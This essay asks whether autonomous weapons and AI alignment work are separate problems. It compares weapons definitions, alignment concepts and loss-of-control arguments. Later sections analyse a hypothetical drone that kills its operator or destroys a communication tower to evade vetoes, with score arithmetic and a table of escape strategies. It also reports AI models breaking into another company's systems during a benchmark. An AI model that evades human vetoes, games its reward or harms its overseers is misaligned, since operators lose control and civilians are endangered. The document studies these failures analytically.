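# Whether autonomous weapons can be separated from work on AI values

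## What autonomous weapons are, what work on AI values is, and what separating them could mean

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Work on AI values is research and engineering intended to make AI systems behave well. That can mean getting a system to do what its user wants, giving it aims that are good for other people too, or proving that it cannot cause certain kinds of harm. Diplomats, military lawyers and campaigners have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, while AI companies and university researchers have done most of the work on values. Both subjects were part of a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

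Some people hold that autonomous weapons and AI values are two problems, each needing its own experts and answers. Others reply that nobody can separate them, because work on both draws on the same methods, the same general-purpose models and often the same people. The argument is hard to follow because the meanings of its main terms shift. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that different groups use competing definitions. "Alignment", the usual name for work on AI values, has no settled meaning either, and "separate" may be the least clear of the three terms.

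### Two official definitions

The most influential definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In military usage, "engage" means attack. The directive's glossary defines "select" as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

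The 2023 text refers to "an operator", where the 2012 wording, reproduced in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, had "a human operator". This changed little in meaning, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the policy, also concluded that the revision preserved the old definition. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The 2023 wording was still in force during the February dispute.

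The definition does not mention artificial intelligence. Just Security gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, and which arguably meets the Pentagon's test. A weapon can also meet the test while a person supervises it. The directive includes a subclass of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which need no approval to attack but which an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage. This is often called having a human "on the loop". If a human has to approve the target first, that person is "in the loop", and the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous because its users intend it to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

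The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the forces field them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though readers sometimes think it does. It binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, as Human Rights Watch points out.

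The second definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States in the CCW decide by consensus and have so far agreed only to continue working through 2028. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises the weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The text is provisional, and the group's members accept no part of it as final until they have agreed on the whole.

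The extra verb, "identify", adds little, because the Pentagon's glossary already includes identification in selection. Other differences matter more. The experts describe a *combination* of components, which could include a targeting computer in one place and a missile launcher in another. The American term is "weapon system", which the directive leaves to a separate military dictionary to define. The experts have no semi-autonomous category. They add that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets, so a drone is still autonomous if an officer tells it to look for tanks of a certain shape. The Pentagon reaches a similar result by excluding general classes of targets, and particular models of tank, from its glossary's definition of a "specific target group". The Pentagon also lists what its directive does not cover, including mines and cyber capabilities,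 while the experts have put off deciding which weapons to exclude.

Both texts contain a phrase about human control, which is a person's informed ability to approve, limit or stop an attack. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The CCW experts settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which reads like a compromise between the two. Nobody has set a threshold for any of these phrases. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, American diplomats described their phrase as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. The CCW experts do list ways to exercise control: limits on the types of target, on the area and duration of an operation and on the number of attacks, and a way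 to switch the weapon off in time.

Those limits show why control and the kill decision need different names. The kill decision is the step of choosing and attacking a particular person, or an object with people in it. A commander who confines a weapon to one valley for one hour has exercised human control over it, but if the weapon then finds and destroys a truck there, no human made the kill decision.

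### Who makes the kill decision in four cases

Landmines are the oldest difficulty for these definitions, because once a soldier has armed one, it can kill without further human intervention. But it is doubtful that a mine "selects" anything, since a pressure fuse reacts to weight without identifying what caused it. The Pentagon avoids the question by explicitly excluding mines from its directive. The CCW already has a protocol on mines, and its experts have kept open the option of excluding certain types of weapon from their characterisation. The soldier who lays a mine chooses the place, and perhaps the period in which it is active, but who it kills depends on who walks there. A weapon can therefore remove the kill decision from human control without containing a computer, and anyone who objects to AI weapons on that ground alone has to object to mines as well.

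Some warships carry an automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx. The crew has only seconds to respond to a fast missile, so they switch on the automatic mode. The system then searches, picks out what it classes as a threat and fires, while an operator watches and can stop it. The gun is an autonomous weapon under the directive and also fits the experts' characterisation. But the Pentagon exempts it from the senior review as long as an operator supervises it, it attacks "materiel" (equipment), and it defends a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

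Usually no kill decision arises here, because a missile has nobody inside. But the exemption also covers crewed aircraft, which are materiel in the ordinary military sense. If the system fires on one, whether correctly or because it has mistaken an airliner for a missile, the machine has made the kill decision, and the operator had a veto but very little time to use it.

The answer seems easy for a drone that finishes an attack after a person has picked the target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles until its operator finds a target, could pursue a chosen target even after losing their radio link. Under the directive, this is terminal guidance, a permitted function of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the operator made the kill decision when he chose the target.

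Weapons are harder to classify when a person selects a group of targets rather than a single one. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the quadcopters could then continue without a radio signal, use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to prioritise among targets that an operator has already selected. The same drone is harder to classify under the CCW experts' wording, because a machine that picks one bomber from a row has arguably selected it, and a weapon can still count as autonomous if a human set its parameters. Just Security also describes a more difficult case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but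 the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one at a time. The glossary rules out treating "any tank of that model" as a selected group, but it doesn't address tanks that belonged to the right group 20 minutes ago. Each drone that picks out a lone tank and decides that it was part of the original formation comes close to making the kill decision itself.

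Often the hardware doesn't show which class a weapon belongs to either. Anduril, an American arms company, sells drones called Altius that can run a whole mission on their own and has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The same drone can therefore fall into either class depending on how its users run it, and outsiders may never learn which they chose. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in terms that led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Just Security reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that the Russian V2U drone can find and attack targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says at one point that nobody has yet fielded true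 end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Claims that such weapons are, or are not, already in use therefore deserve some caution.

The last case is software that only proposes targets, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, which searches surveillance data for them. The program ranks candidates on a screen and an officer approves one. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a free-standing program appears to fall outside it, although the same function inside a weapon ("cuing potential targets to operators") would be semi-autonomous. The program also falls outside the experts' characterisation, because a human intervenes by making the decision to kill.

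How much control the officer has is a separate question, and depends on their ability to make an informed decision to approve or refuse. An officer with an hour, the raw footage and a lawyer has much more control than one with ten seconds and a confidence score, even though both press the same button. The CSIS paper proposes widening the American definition to any "agent", including software that commands weapons from a distance, but it keeps the test of no further human intervention, so software that only makes proposals would fall outside its definition too. A House draft of a defence bill goes further and would require Pentagon guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

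The distinction between AI that proposes targets and AI that selects them may not last long. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, US targeting doctrine as revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The officer at the screen would then monitor the system's actions, as the sailor beside the automatic gun does. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

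International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs the attack in all four cases. It has three central rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do whatever is feasible to spare civilians, both in planning the attack and in carrying it out. A weapon's behavior can conform to these rules or break them, but the CCW experts provisionally agree that the duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and never on machines.

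### Three aims of work on AI values

Suppose an AI system controls the drip pumps that give sedatives to patients on a hospital ward. One night the ward is short of staff, and the manager tells the system to keep everybody asleep until six.

Intent alignment means that a system tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. The definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018). The system on the ward is aligned in this sense if it tries to keep the patients asleep as the manager wishes, whether or not the manager should have given the order. If it miscalculates and half of them wake at four, it is still aligned but has been incompetent, which Christiano treats as a different fault from misalignment.

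Value alignment means that a system acts on values that are good for the people it affects, not only for its operator. Such a system would give weight to the patients, most of whom have no medical need of sedation, and might refuse the order or call a doctor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several kinds of alignment that people confuse. A system might follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, or it might follow moral values, and these can conflict. He also asked whose values a system should follow, since a patient, her daughter and her doctor may all disagree about a sedative. He argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair, without waiting for agreement on which morality is true.

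Provably safe AI is AI with a machine-checked proof that specified harmful behaviours cannot occur, given stated assumptions about the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for it in *Provably safe systems* (2023). A proof may be very hard to find but easy to check, so people could let a powerful AI search for the proof and trust only a small, simple program that checks it. David Dalrymple and colleagues described three parts of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024): a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces the proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

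On the ward, the specification could be a ceiling on the dose. Write *d(t)* for the amount of drug that a patient has received in the hour up to time *t*, and *D* for the highest safe amount. The specification is then

*d(t) ≤ D* for every time *t*,

and the proof has to show that this holds in every course of events that the world model allows. The model might assume that the flow sensor is accurate to within two per cent and that the bag contains the drug at the strength on its label. If a nurse hangs a bag of double strength, the proof is still valid, but it no longer describes this ward, and the patient may get too much. And if every assumption holds, the system can still keep a ward full of people needlessly asleep all night at just under *D*, because nobody wrote a specification against that.

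A system might have any of these properties without the others. For example, the obedient pump can lack a proof, and even a pump with a proof can carry out a bad order. Researchers use the word corrigibility for a system's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it, overrule it or shut it down. A pump that lets a nurse stop it in mid-dose is corrigible in that respect, even if it has other faults.

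### Four senses of "separate"

The claim that autonomous weapons and AI values are separate issues may be technical, meaning that engineers need different methods for each. The dispute is then about whether engineers would use the same training, tests and proofs to stop a drone from firing on an ambulance as they use to make a ward system dependable. Evidence about how people build the two kinds of system would do much to settle it.

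The claim may instead be moral, meaning that different arguments settle the two questions. Someone with no view on what values a machine should have might still think it is wrong for any machine to kill a person. Facts about shared code would not count against that position. A critic would instead need to argue that nobody can say what is wrong with the weapon without also saying what a well-behaved AI system would do.

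In the legal sense, autonomous weapons and work on AI values are separate if different rules and forums govern them. Testing this means checking treaties, statutes and mandates for who has authority over a weapon, who has it over a general-purpose model, and what happens when the model is inside the weapon.

The professional sense of separation concerns whether an individual researcher can do one kind of work without serving the other. Someone who publishes a better way of making models follow instructions may never meet a soldier, yet an arms company may use the method a month later. Such research is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, or both protective and harmful ones. Whether the researcher has served the arms company depends partly on how the method reached it and partly on one's view of how responsible people are for what others do with their work.

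A person can accept separation in one of these senses and deny it in another. An engineer may think that autonomous weapons and work on AI values use exactly the same technical methods, but that diplomats in Geneva should handle weapons and a different regulator should handle chatbots. A pacifist may hold that the wrong of a machine killing a person has nothing to do with AI values, and still refuse a job at an AI company because she doubts that her work would stay out of weapons.

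## The case that weapons and AI values are separate problems

Two groups that disagree about most things in AI both treat weapons and AI values as separate problems. People who fear losing control of very advanced AI tend to regard weapons as a side issue, and many who campaign against weapons already in service think the same of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Another argument for separating the problems rests on what "alignment" means rather than on either group's priorities.

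### Loss of control without weapons

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre (2020) tried to persuade the people most worried about advanced AI to take autonomous weapons seriously. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. He had the impression that many effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, thought autonomous weapons were a problem for others to work on, but he had never seen them argue this in detail.

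The argument is roughly that giving an AI system weapons makes no difference to whether humanity keeps control. Suppose an armed system begins to use its weapons against its operators' wishes. If the operators eventually stop it, even after a terrible disaster, then it was never capable enough to end human control for good. If they never stop it, however long they try, then it could have obtained weapons by itself or done without them. The decision to arm it therefore affects only smaller disasters, which people survive and can learn from.

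People who reason this way also doubt that weapons would be much use to such a system. A system that ran companies better than people do could legally acquire money, land and political influence, and could pay people to cooperate. Humans have wiped out many species by taking over their habitat rather than by hunting them. Firing a few stolen missiles might even hurt the system's chances, since it would give every government a reason to shut down the data centres the system runs on.

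A dangerous system could just as well come from a company trying to automate scientific research or sell a profitable service as from a military laboratory, and armed forces are often more cautious about new technology than companies are. Aguirre accepts part of this. In his list of parallels between autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks), he calls military involvement inevitable for the weapons but only "possible" for AGI. If a company builds AGI for commercial purposes, strict rules on weapons may never apply to that company.

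An incident in July 2026 fits this picture. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on a cyberattack benchmark. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* also reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that OpenAI had directed the models to do the task and that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function (the score that training teaches a model to pursue). Whichever description is right, the failure happened in a company's test of its own models and involved no weapon in the ordinary sense.

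It also happened in a field that the debate on autonomous weapons mostly leaves out. The Pentagon's directive excludes cyber capabilities, and Aguirre sets cyberweapons aside as a distinct issue. Yet according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, the military analyst Paul Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, because AI can act there without waiting for ships and fuel. If he is right, most proposals on autonomous weapons would not cover the military use that comes closest to the feared loss of control.

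However, the argument assumes that a system's ability to escape control is fixed, when it may depend partly on what the system starts with. At some level of capability, *h*, a system could take control with only a network connection. At a lower level, *a*, it could do so if it already commanded an armed force. The argument is right about systems below *a*, which would fail even with weapons, and about systems above *h*, which don't need them. Between *a* and *h*, access to weapons decides the outcome. Defenders can reply that this range is narrow, or that AI will progress through it quickly. They may be right, but nobody has measured either level, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so safely.

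The argument still supports a more modest claim, that keeping AI away from weapons would not be enough to keep it under control, because a system above *h* could escape control without them. Preventing loss of control therefore requires work that no policy on weapons can replace.

### Harm without advanced AI

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often have a much simpler machine in mind. Elizabeth Minor describes one in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to the British parliament in April 2023 for the disarmament group Article 36. The weapon's sensors gather information, and its software calculates whether this matches a "target profile", a coded stand-in for a human concept such as "tank". If it matches, the weapon applies force. Minor argues that every profile also fits things other than the intended targets. For example, a tank profile might consist of a hot engine, a certain size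 and a certain speed, which a combine harvester could also have.

None of these steps requires anything like a mind, and neither do most of Minor's remedies. She would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, and weapons whose users cannot understand them or limit where and for how long they operate. She would require meaningful human control over the rest. She also wants the British government to answer practical questions, such as how long a weapon may search and how many times it may use force in a single attack. A legislator could settle these without a theory of what values a machine should have. Minor also warns against implying that a weapon can have agency or responsibility, since it is a tool and people have to apply the law. Alignment researchers, by contrast, routinely talk about what a system is "trying" to do.

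Some critics go further and say that concern about superintelligence does harm, because focusing on unlikely catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the "distraction argument". The paper is about AI research in general, but the argument applies easily to weapons, since a civilian whose car matches a target profile is in danger now, whatever happens with AGI.

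Khlaaf makes a related complaint about the public dispute between AI companies and the Pentagon. She argues that debate about human oversight and companies' red lines (uses they declare they will not permit) obscures the real problem, which is that generative AI invents things and performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. She told reporters that the emphasis on speed in the American use of AI to help plan air attacks on Iran was "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*. Her accuracy figure, often about 50 per cent, does not describe the technology as a whole, because accuracy varies widely with the model and the task. But her argument does not depend on that figure, because even a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time will get many people killed if an air force uses it on thousands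 of targets.

However, Khlaaf is worried about generative AI, so her work is awkward to cite for the claim that the harm comes from sensors and simple software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, is awkward for the same reason. It agrees that fully autonomous weapons are nothing new, but says the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of operation than older systems could handle. Its examples include the reported use of Claude in the Iran war, through the Pentagon's Maven software, and Claude is the sort of model that research on AI values is about. Even Minor, who wrote before any of this, asks whether it is acceptable for a soldier to use a weapon whose target profile was produced by machine learning, so that the soldier doesn't know which physical features it will treat as a target. AI safety researchers have worked on that kind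 of opacity for years.

The distraction argument is weaker still as evidence that the problems are separate. It assumes that attention is limited, which is plausible, and that worry about superintelligence reduces work on weapons. *Mind the Gap* reports the second claim as a critique but does not try to prove it. People worried about loss of control make the reverse complaint, that weapons use up effort that should go to preventing extinction. Even two parts of one problem can compete for attention, as surgeons and nurses compete for funding within a hospital.

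### The argument from what alignment means

The remaining argument needs no forecast about AI and no ranking of harms. It concerns intent alignment, and it goes like this:

1. Intent alignment is fidelity to an operator.
2. A system can be faithful to an operator who wants anything at all, including somebody's death.
3. Whether a weapon is acceptable depends at least partly on whom its operator wants to kill and why, or on whether a machine should kill anyone.
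4. Fidelity settles neither of these questions.
5. So success at intent alignment cannot show that a weapon is acceptable.

If one commander sends a drone to destroy an artillery battery, another sends an identical drone to destroy a clinic, and both drones do exactly what their commanders want, then the engineers have achieved intent alignment in both cases. The second attack was wrong because of its target and the commander's order, which the engineers' research does not address.

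Real components can be just as neutral. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years, discusses a Pentagon drone-swarm trial that used the company's open models. She describes the disputed component as a "voice-to-digital" tool, which turns speech into digital form. Such a tool works well if its output matches what the commander said, whether that was "return to base" or "attack". Shoker doubts that anyone can judge such a model separately from the weapon system around it, and she is probably right if the question is whether OpenAI helped to build a weapon. But the argument above is only that the tool's accuracy cannot justify the attack.

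The argument is valid, and its premises are hard to dispute as long as "alignment" means intent alignment. It shows that intent alignment is not *sufficient* for an acceptable weapon, but leaves open whether it is *necessary*. A weapon can be unacceptable because intent alignment fails, as when a drone attacks the clinic though its commander wanted it to attack the battery. The case against separation is in large part about how such failures arise in weapons.

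Provably safe AI, much like intent alignment, can leave open whether a weapon is morally acceptable. A proof that a drone will never fire outside a marked area cannot show that the people inside it deserve to be attacked. A proof that the drone met a specification protecting civilians would be relevant to whether the weapon was acceptable, but only because someone had already put a moral judgment into the specification.

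For value alignment, the argument fails at its second premise. A value-aligned weapon must weigh the good of the people it might kill, among others. It cannot serve every goal, since it would have to refuse the order to destroy the clinic. So if engineers somehow knew that a weapon was value-aligned, they would know something important about whom it would attack and whether those attacks were acceptable. Someone who thinks that no machine should ever kill could still object to the weapon, but that objection needs its own arguments.

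According to Aguirre, a weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also resist legitimate correction, but one that cannot refuse removes a human barrier to atrocity, because a soldier might have said no. The ward manager's sedation order posed the same conflict. A designer has to resolve it, even if only by default, and that is a decision about AI values.

In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a commenter on Aguirre's post argues that a dilemma about how to design a weapon is not a reason to refuse to build it. The commenter says that different designers will answer the moral questions differently, and that critics have to show these answers will be worse than what soldiers do now. The commenter adds that AGI will almost certainly make such decisions one day, so people had "better figure it out". This argument is meant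 to defend autonomous weapons, but it abandons the claim that weapons and AI values are separate problems, because it treats the weapon as an early case of a question that every advanced system will raise.

How strong the argument is therefore depends on what AI developers are trying to achieve. If they want only obedient tools, almost all the moral responsibility for a weapon lies with the people who use it. The more they try to give systems good values of their own, the harder it becomes to treat lethal orders as separate from that work.

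### Two communities that seldom meet

People who work on AI safety and people who work on arms control have had surprisingly little to do with each other. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes AI researchers as "largely isolated from military governance conversations". Defence officials led early efforts at regulation, with limited technical input from scientists. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) was still calling for venues where the two sides could talk. It advised AI experts to learn how arms-control specialists think about verification, deterrence and strategic stability, which suggests that they were not expected to know already. Both papers argue that AI researchers should have more influence, which is some reason to stress the gap, but their description is believable.

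The two fields do have some contact. Shoker writes that OpenAI often asked her for feedback on its military usage policies. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) profiles Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense who now leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security and was due to speak on 1 December in a discussion of AI and catastrophic risk. Campaigners also have contacts with the armed forces. According to Minor, the coordinator of the Stop Killer Robots coalition also sat on the British defence ministry's AI ethics panel in 2023. But a few people changing jobs or joining panels is much less contact than two fields reading each other's research.

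Ordinary causes would keep the communities apart even if they were studying the same thing. Military work is often secret, and diplomats and computer scientists go to different conferences. Aguirre adds that many bodies that govern AI deliberately leave out military questions because agreement is easier without them. The distance between the communities would be some evidence of a real boundary between the subjects if they had looked closely at each other's work and found nothing they could use.

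A safety researcher may ignore weapons because the two problems overlap. If she already works on making AI systems do what people intend, she can agree that this matters for weapons and still see no new research question in them. Her absence from arms control meetings is then very weak evidence of whether her results apply to weapons.

Separate communities have also worked on the same problem under different names before. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that AI safety and AI ethics research are siloed, even though the two fields are much closer to each other than either is to arms control. Yet it pairs "transparency" in ethics with "interpretability" in safety, because both deal with the opacity of models, and "accountability" with "scalable oversight", because both deal with how people can reliably supervise complex systems. "Meaningful human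 control" seems to be another name for part of this supervision problem, although the diplomats who use the phrase are also asking who is legally responsible.

The social distance between people who work on weapons and people who work on AI values is poor evidence that the two problems are separate. It may still matter in practice, because people who never meet are likely to build separate institutions, which become hard to merge over time.

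### Weapons as a direct route from error to death

The main reply to all of this is that an AI system's mistakes can kill people more directly when it controls weapons. When a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, a nurse may notice before the patient takes it. Once a commander has activated an autonomous weapon, its choice of target leads directly to an attack. The argument that weapons make no difference to loss of control does not rebut this, since it includes the concession that they make a difference to every lesser disaster.

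One version of the reply concerns hijacking. *If you are worried about dangerous AI*, a blog post, describes a scenario in which AI systems are very good at breaking into computers, and concludes that the most important thing to discuss is how to ban or strictly limit weapons they could take over. It rightly includes remote-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones, because a drone that needs a human's approval for every shot is no safer than an autonomous one if an intruder can forge the approval. But then the danger comes from the weapon's network connection and has little to do with who normally makes the kill decision, so someone could want much better security for every armed drone without having a view on autonomous weapons.

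The reply is stronger when it concerns a weapon's own errors. In the interview Rodriguez summarises, Scharre worries about automation in nuclear command, where a weapon must always work when the authorities order its use and never work when they don't. A system doesn't have to be superintelligent to fire a weapon without an order. He also expects competition for speed to push people out of the loop over the coming decades, which would leave fewer people able to catch such an error.

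Aguirre gives a rough calculation of what is at stake. Suppose that *N* soldiers would die in a war between human armies, and that the war has a probability *p* of escalating into a nuclear exchange that kills *M* people. Expected deaths are then *N + pM*. If machines replace the soldiers but raise the probability of escalation to *q*, expected deaths are *qM*. The machines cost more lives than they save whenever

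*q − p > N/M*.

Aguirre takes *N* to be tens of thousands at most and *M* to be between one and seven billion. With 50,000 soldiers and one billion nuclear deaths, a one-in-20,000 increase in risk would cancel the benefit. His figure for soldiers is too low for a war like the one in Ukraine, but even half a million military deaths would raise the threshold only to one in 2,000.

The argument's weak point is that nobody knows *q*. Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to raise the risk of escalation because they would react to one another unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene. That is plausible, but governments might also feel less pressure to retaliate for a destroyed drone than for a dead crew, in which case *q* might be lower than *p*.

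If Aguirre is right, people who worry about AI catastrophes have a strong reason to care about autonomous weapons, but dealing with those weapons may not require their expertise. Negotiators used hotlines and inspections to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. They might limit the number and speed of autonomous weapons in similar ways, without discussing what values a machine should have.

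## The case that a lethal weapon is itself an alignment problem

When a drone attacks a clinic instead of the artillery battery its commander chose, intent alignment appears to have failed. Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) start from failures of this kind in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*. They argue that the challenge with autonomous weapons is making sure they kill only the right people and destroy only the right objects, not that they can kill and destroy at all.

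### Writing down the right targets

An engineer who wants a machine to attack only lawful targets has to turn that instruction into something the machine can compute. Often this is an objective function, which gives each outcome a number so that training can push the system towards outcomes with higher numbers. Hartridge and Walker-Munro discuss why it is difficult to specify a sensible goal this way. They also discuss why an intelligent system can still pursue a stupid goal, since intelligence helps a system reach its goal but doesn't improve the goal.

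The rule of distinction shows how hard the specification is. A soldier asleep in his barracks is a lawful target, but the same soldier with his hands up is not. A farmer who carries shells to a gun crew may lose his protection from attack while he does it and regain it when he goes home. His clothes and body heat may be the same all day. His protection depends on what he is doing and why, which no sensor measures directly. The engineer therefore has to use a stand-in, like Minor's target profiles, and training rewards the machine for finding the stand-in.

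She could instead train the system on past strikes and let it infer the rule, but that is also dangerous. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) describes a neural network, designed for Pittsburgh hospitals, that identified asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia. Asthmatics in the records had done well because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. The network had learned the records correctly, but a hospital that followed its advice might have sent asthmatics home to die. Similarly, a weapon trained on strikes that commanders approved would learn what commanders tend to approve, including their mistakes.

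*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides alignment into a normative problem (specifying how a system should act) and a technical problem (ensuring that it complies). Weapon designers face both. They have a head start on the normative problem because states have already agreed on a law of war, whereas no treaty covers how a chatbot should talk to people. But an agreed rule may still be very hard to compute. For example, no treaty puts a number on "excessive" harm to civilians.

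Failures also have legal consequences. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes that a seriously unreliable or unpredictable weapon may count as indiscriminate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out the view of some critics that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by their technical nature, whoever uses them. That claim is too broad, because it does not hold for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea. But a state that cannot say what its weapon will attack will struggle to show that it is respecting the law, and Hartridge and Walker-Munro treat this as part of the alignment problem.

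### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Their article introduces the problem with a hypothetical that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, presented at a military conference in London in May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) reported it in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In the hypothetical, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. Because the drone got points for destroying sites and the operator sometimes refused permission, it killed the operator. After the trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

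No such test took place. Hamilton had told the story in the past tense, as something "we" had done, and it spread widely on social media. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reported that an Air Force spokesperson then denied running any such simulation. On 2 June the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added a correction. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", he said, because the outcome was plausible anyway. The correction appears on the page of Law and the Future of War, a podcast on which Hartridge and Walker-Munro discussed the case. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* reported that he also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way.

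Because its events are fictional, the story is not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but its argument about what happens when a system's score conflicts with its operator's wishes may still be sound. The drone in the story starts out semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, because a person has to approve every target, and it becomes autonomous only by getting rid of that person.

### What a veto costs

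Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites on each mission and gets 10 points for each one it destroys. It has to ask before each attack, and the operator refuses three times in ten on average, perhaps because a site is next to a school. If the drone obeys, it can expect to destroy seven sites and score 70. If it kills the operator first, nobody can refuse. Even if this uses up a missile it needed for one of the sites, it destroys the other nine and scores 90.

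More generally, let there be *n* sites worth *r* points each, and let *v* be the probability of a veto. Obedience earns *nr(1 − v)* on average. Escaping the veto earns *nr − c*, where *c* is the number of points that the escape costs. Escape gets the higher score whenever

*nrv > c*.

The left-hand side is the number of points the drone loses through the operator's vetoes, which here is 10 × 10 × 0.3 = 30. It would lose only 10 by killing the operator.

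The drone can be misaligned without being hostile or afraid of being switched off. Soares (2017), then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point in a talk at Google, where he used the example of the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. In the transcript, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the broom runs a program that looks for the actions that maximize its score, and the cauldron overflows.

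Now suppose the trainers take away 100 points for killing the operator, and later another 100 for destroying the communication tower. Say attacking the tower uses up 15 points' worth of missiles and time, and flying out of radio range before attacking uses up 20.

| The drone's plan | Score with no penalties | Score after the first penalty | Score after both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
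| Kill the operator | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Destroy the tower | 85 | 85 | −15 |
| Fly out of radio range | 80 | 80 | 80 |

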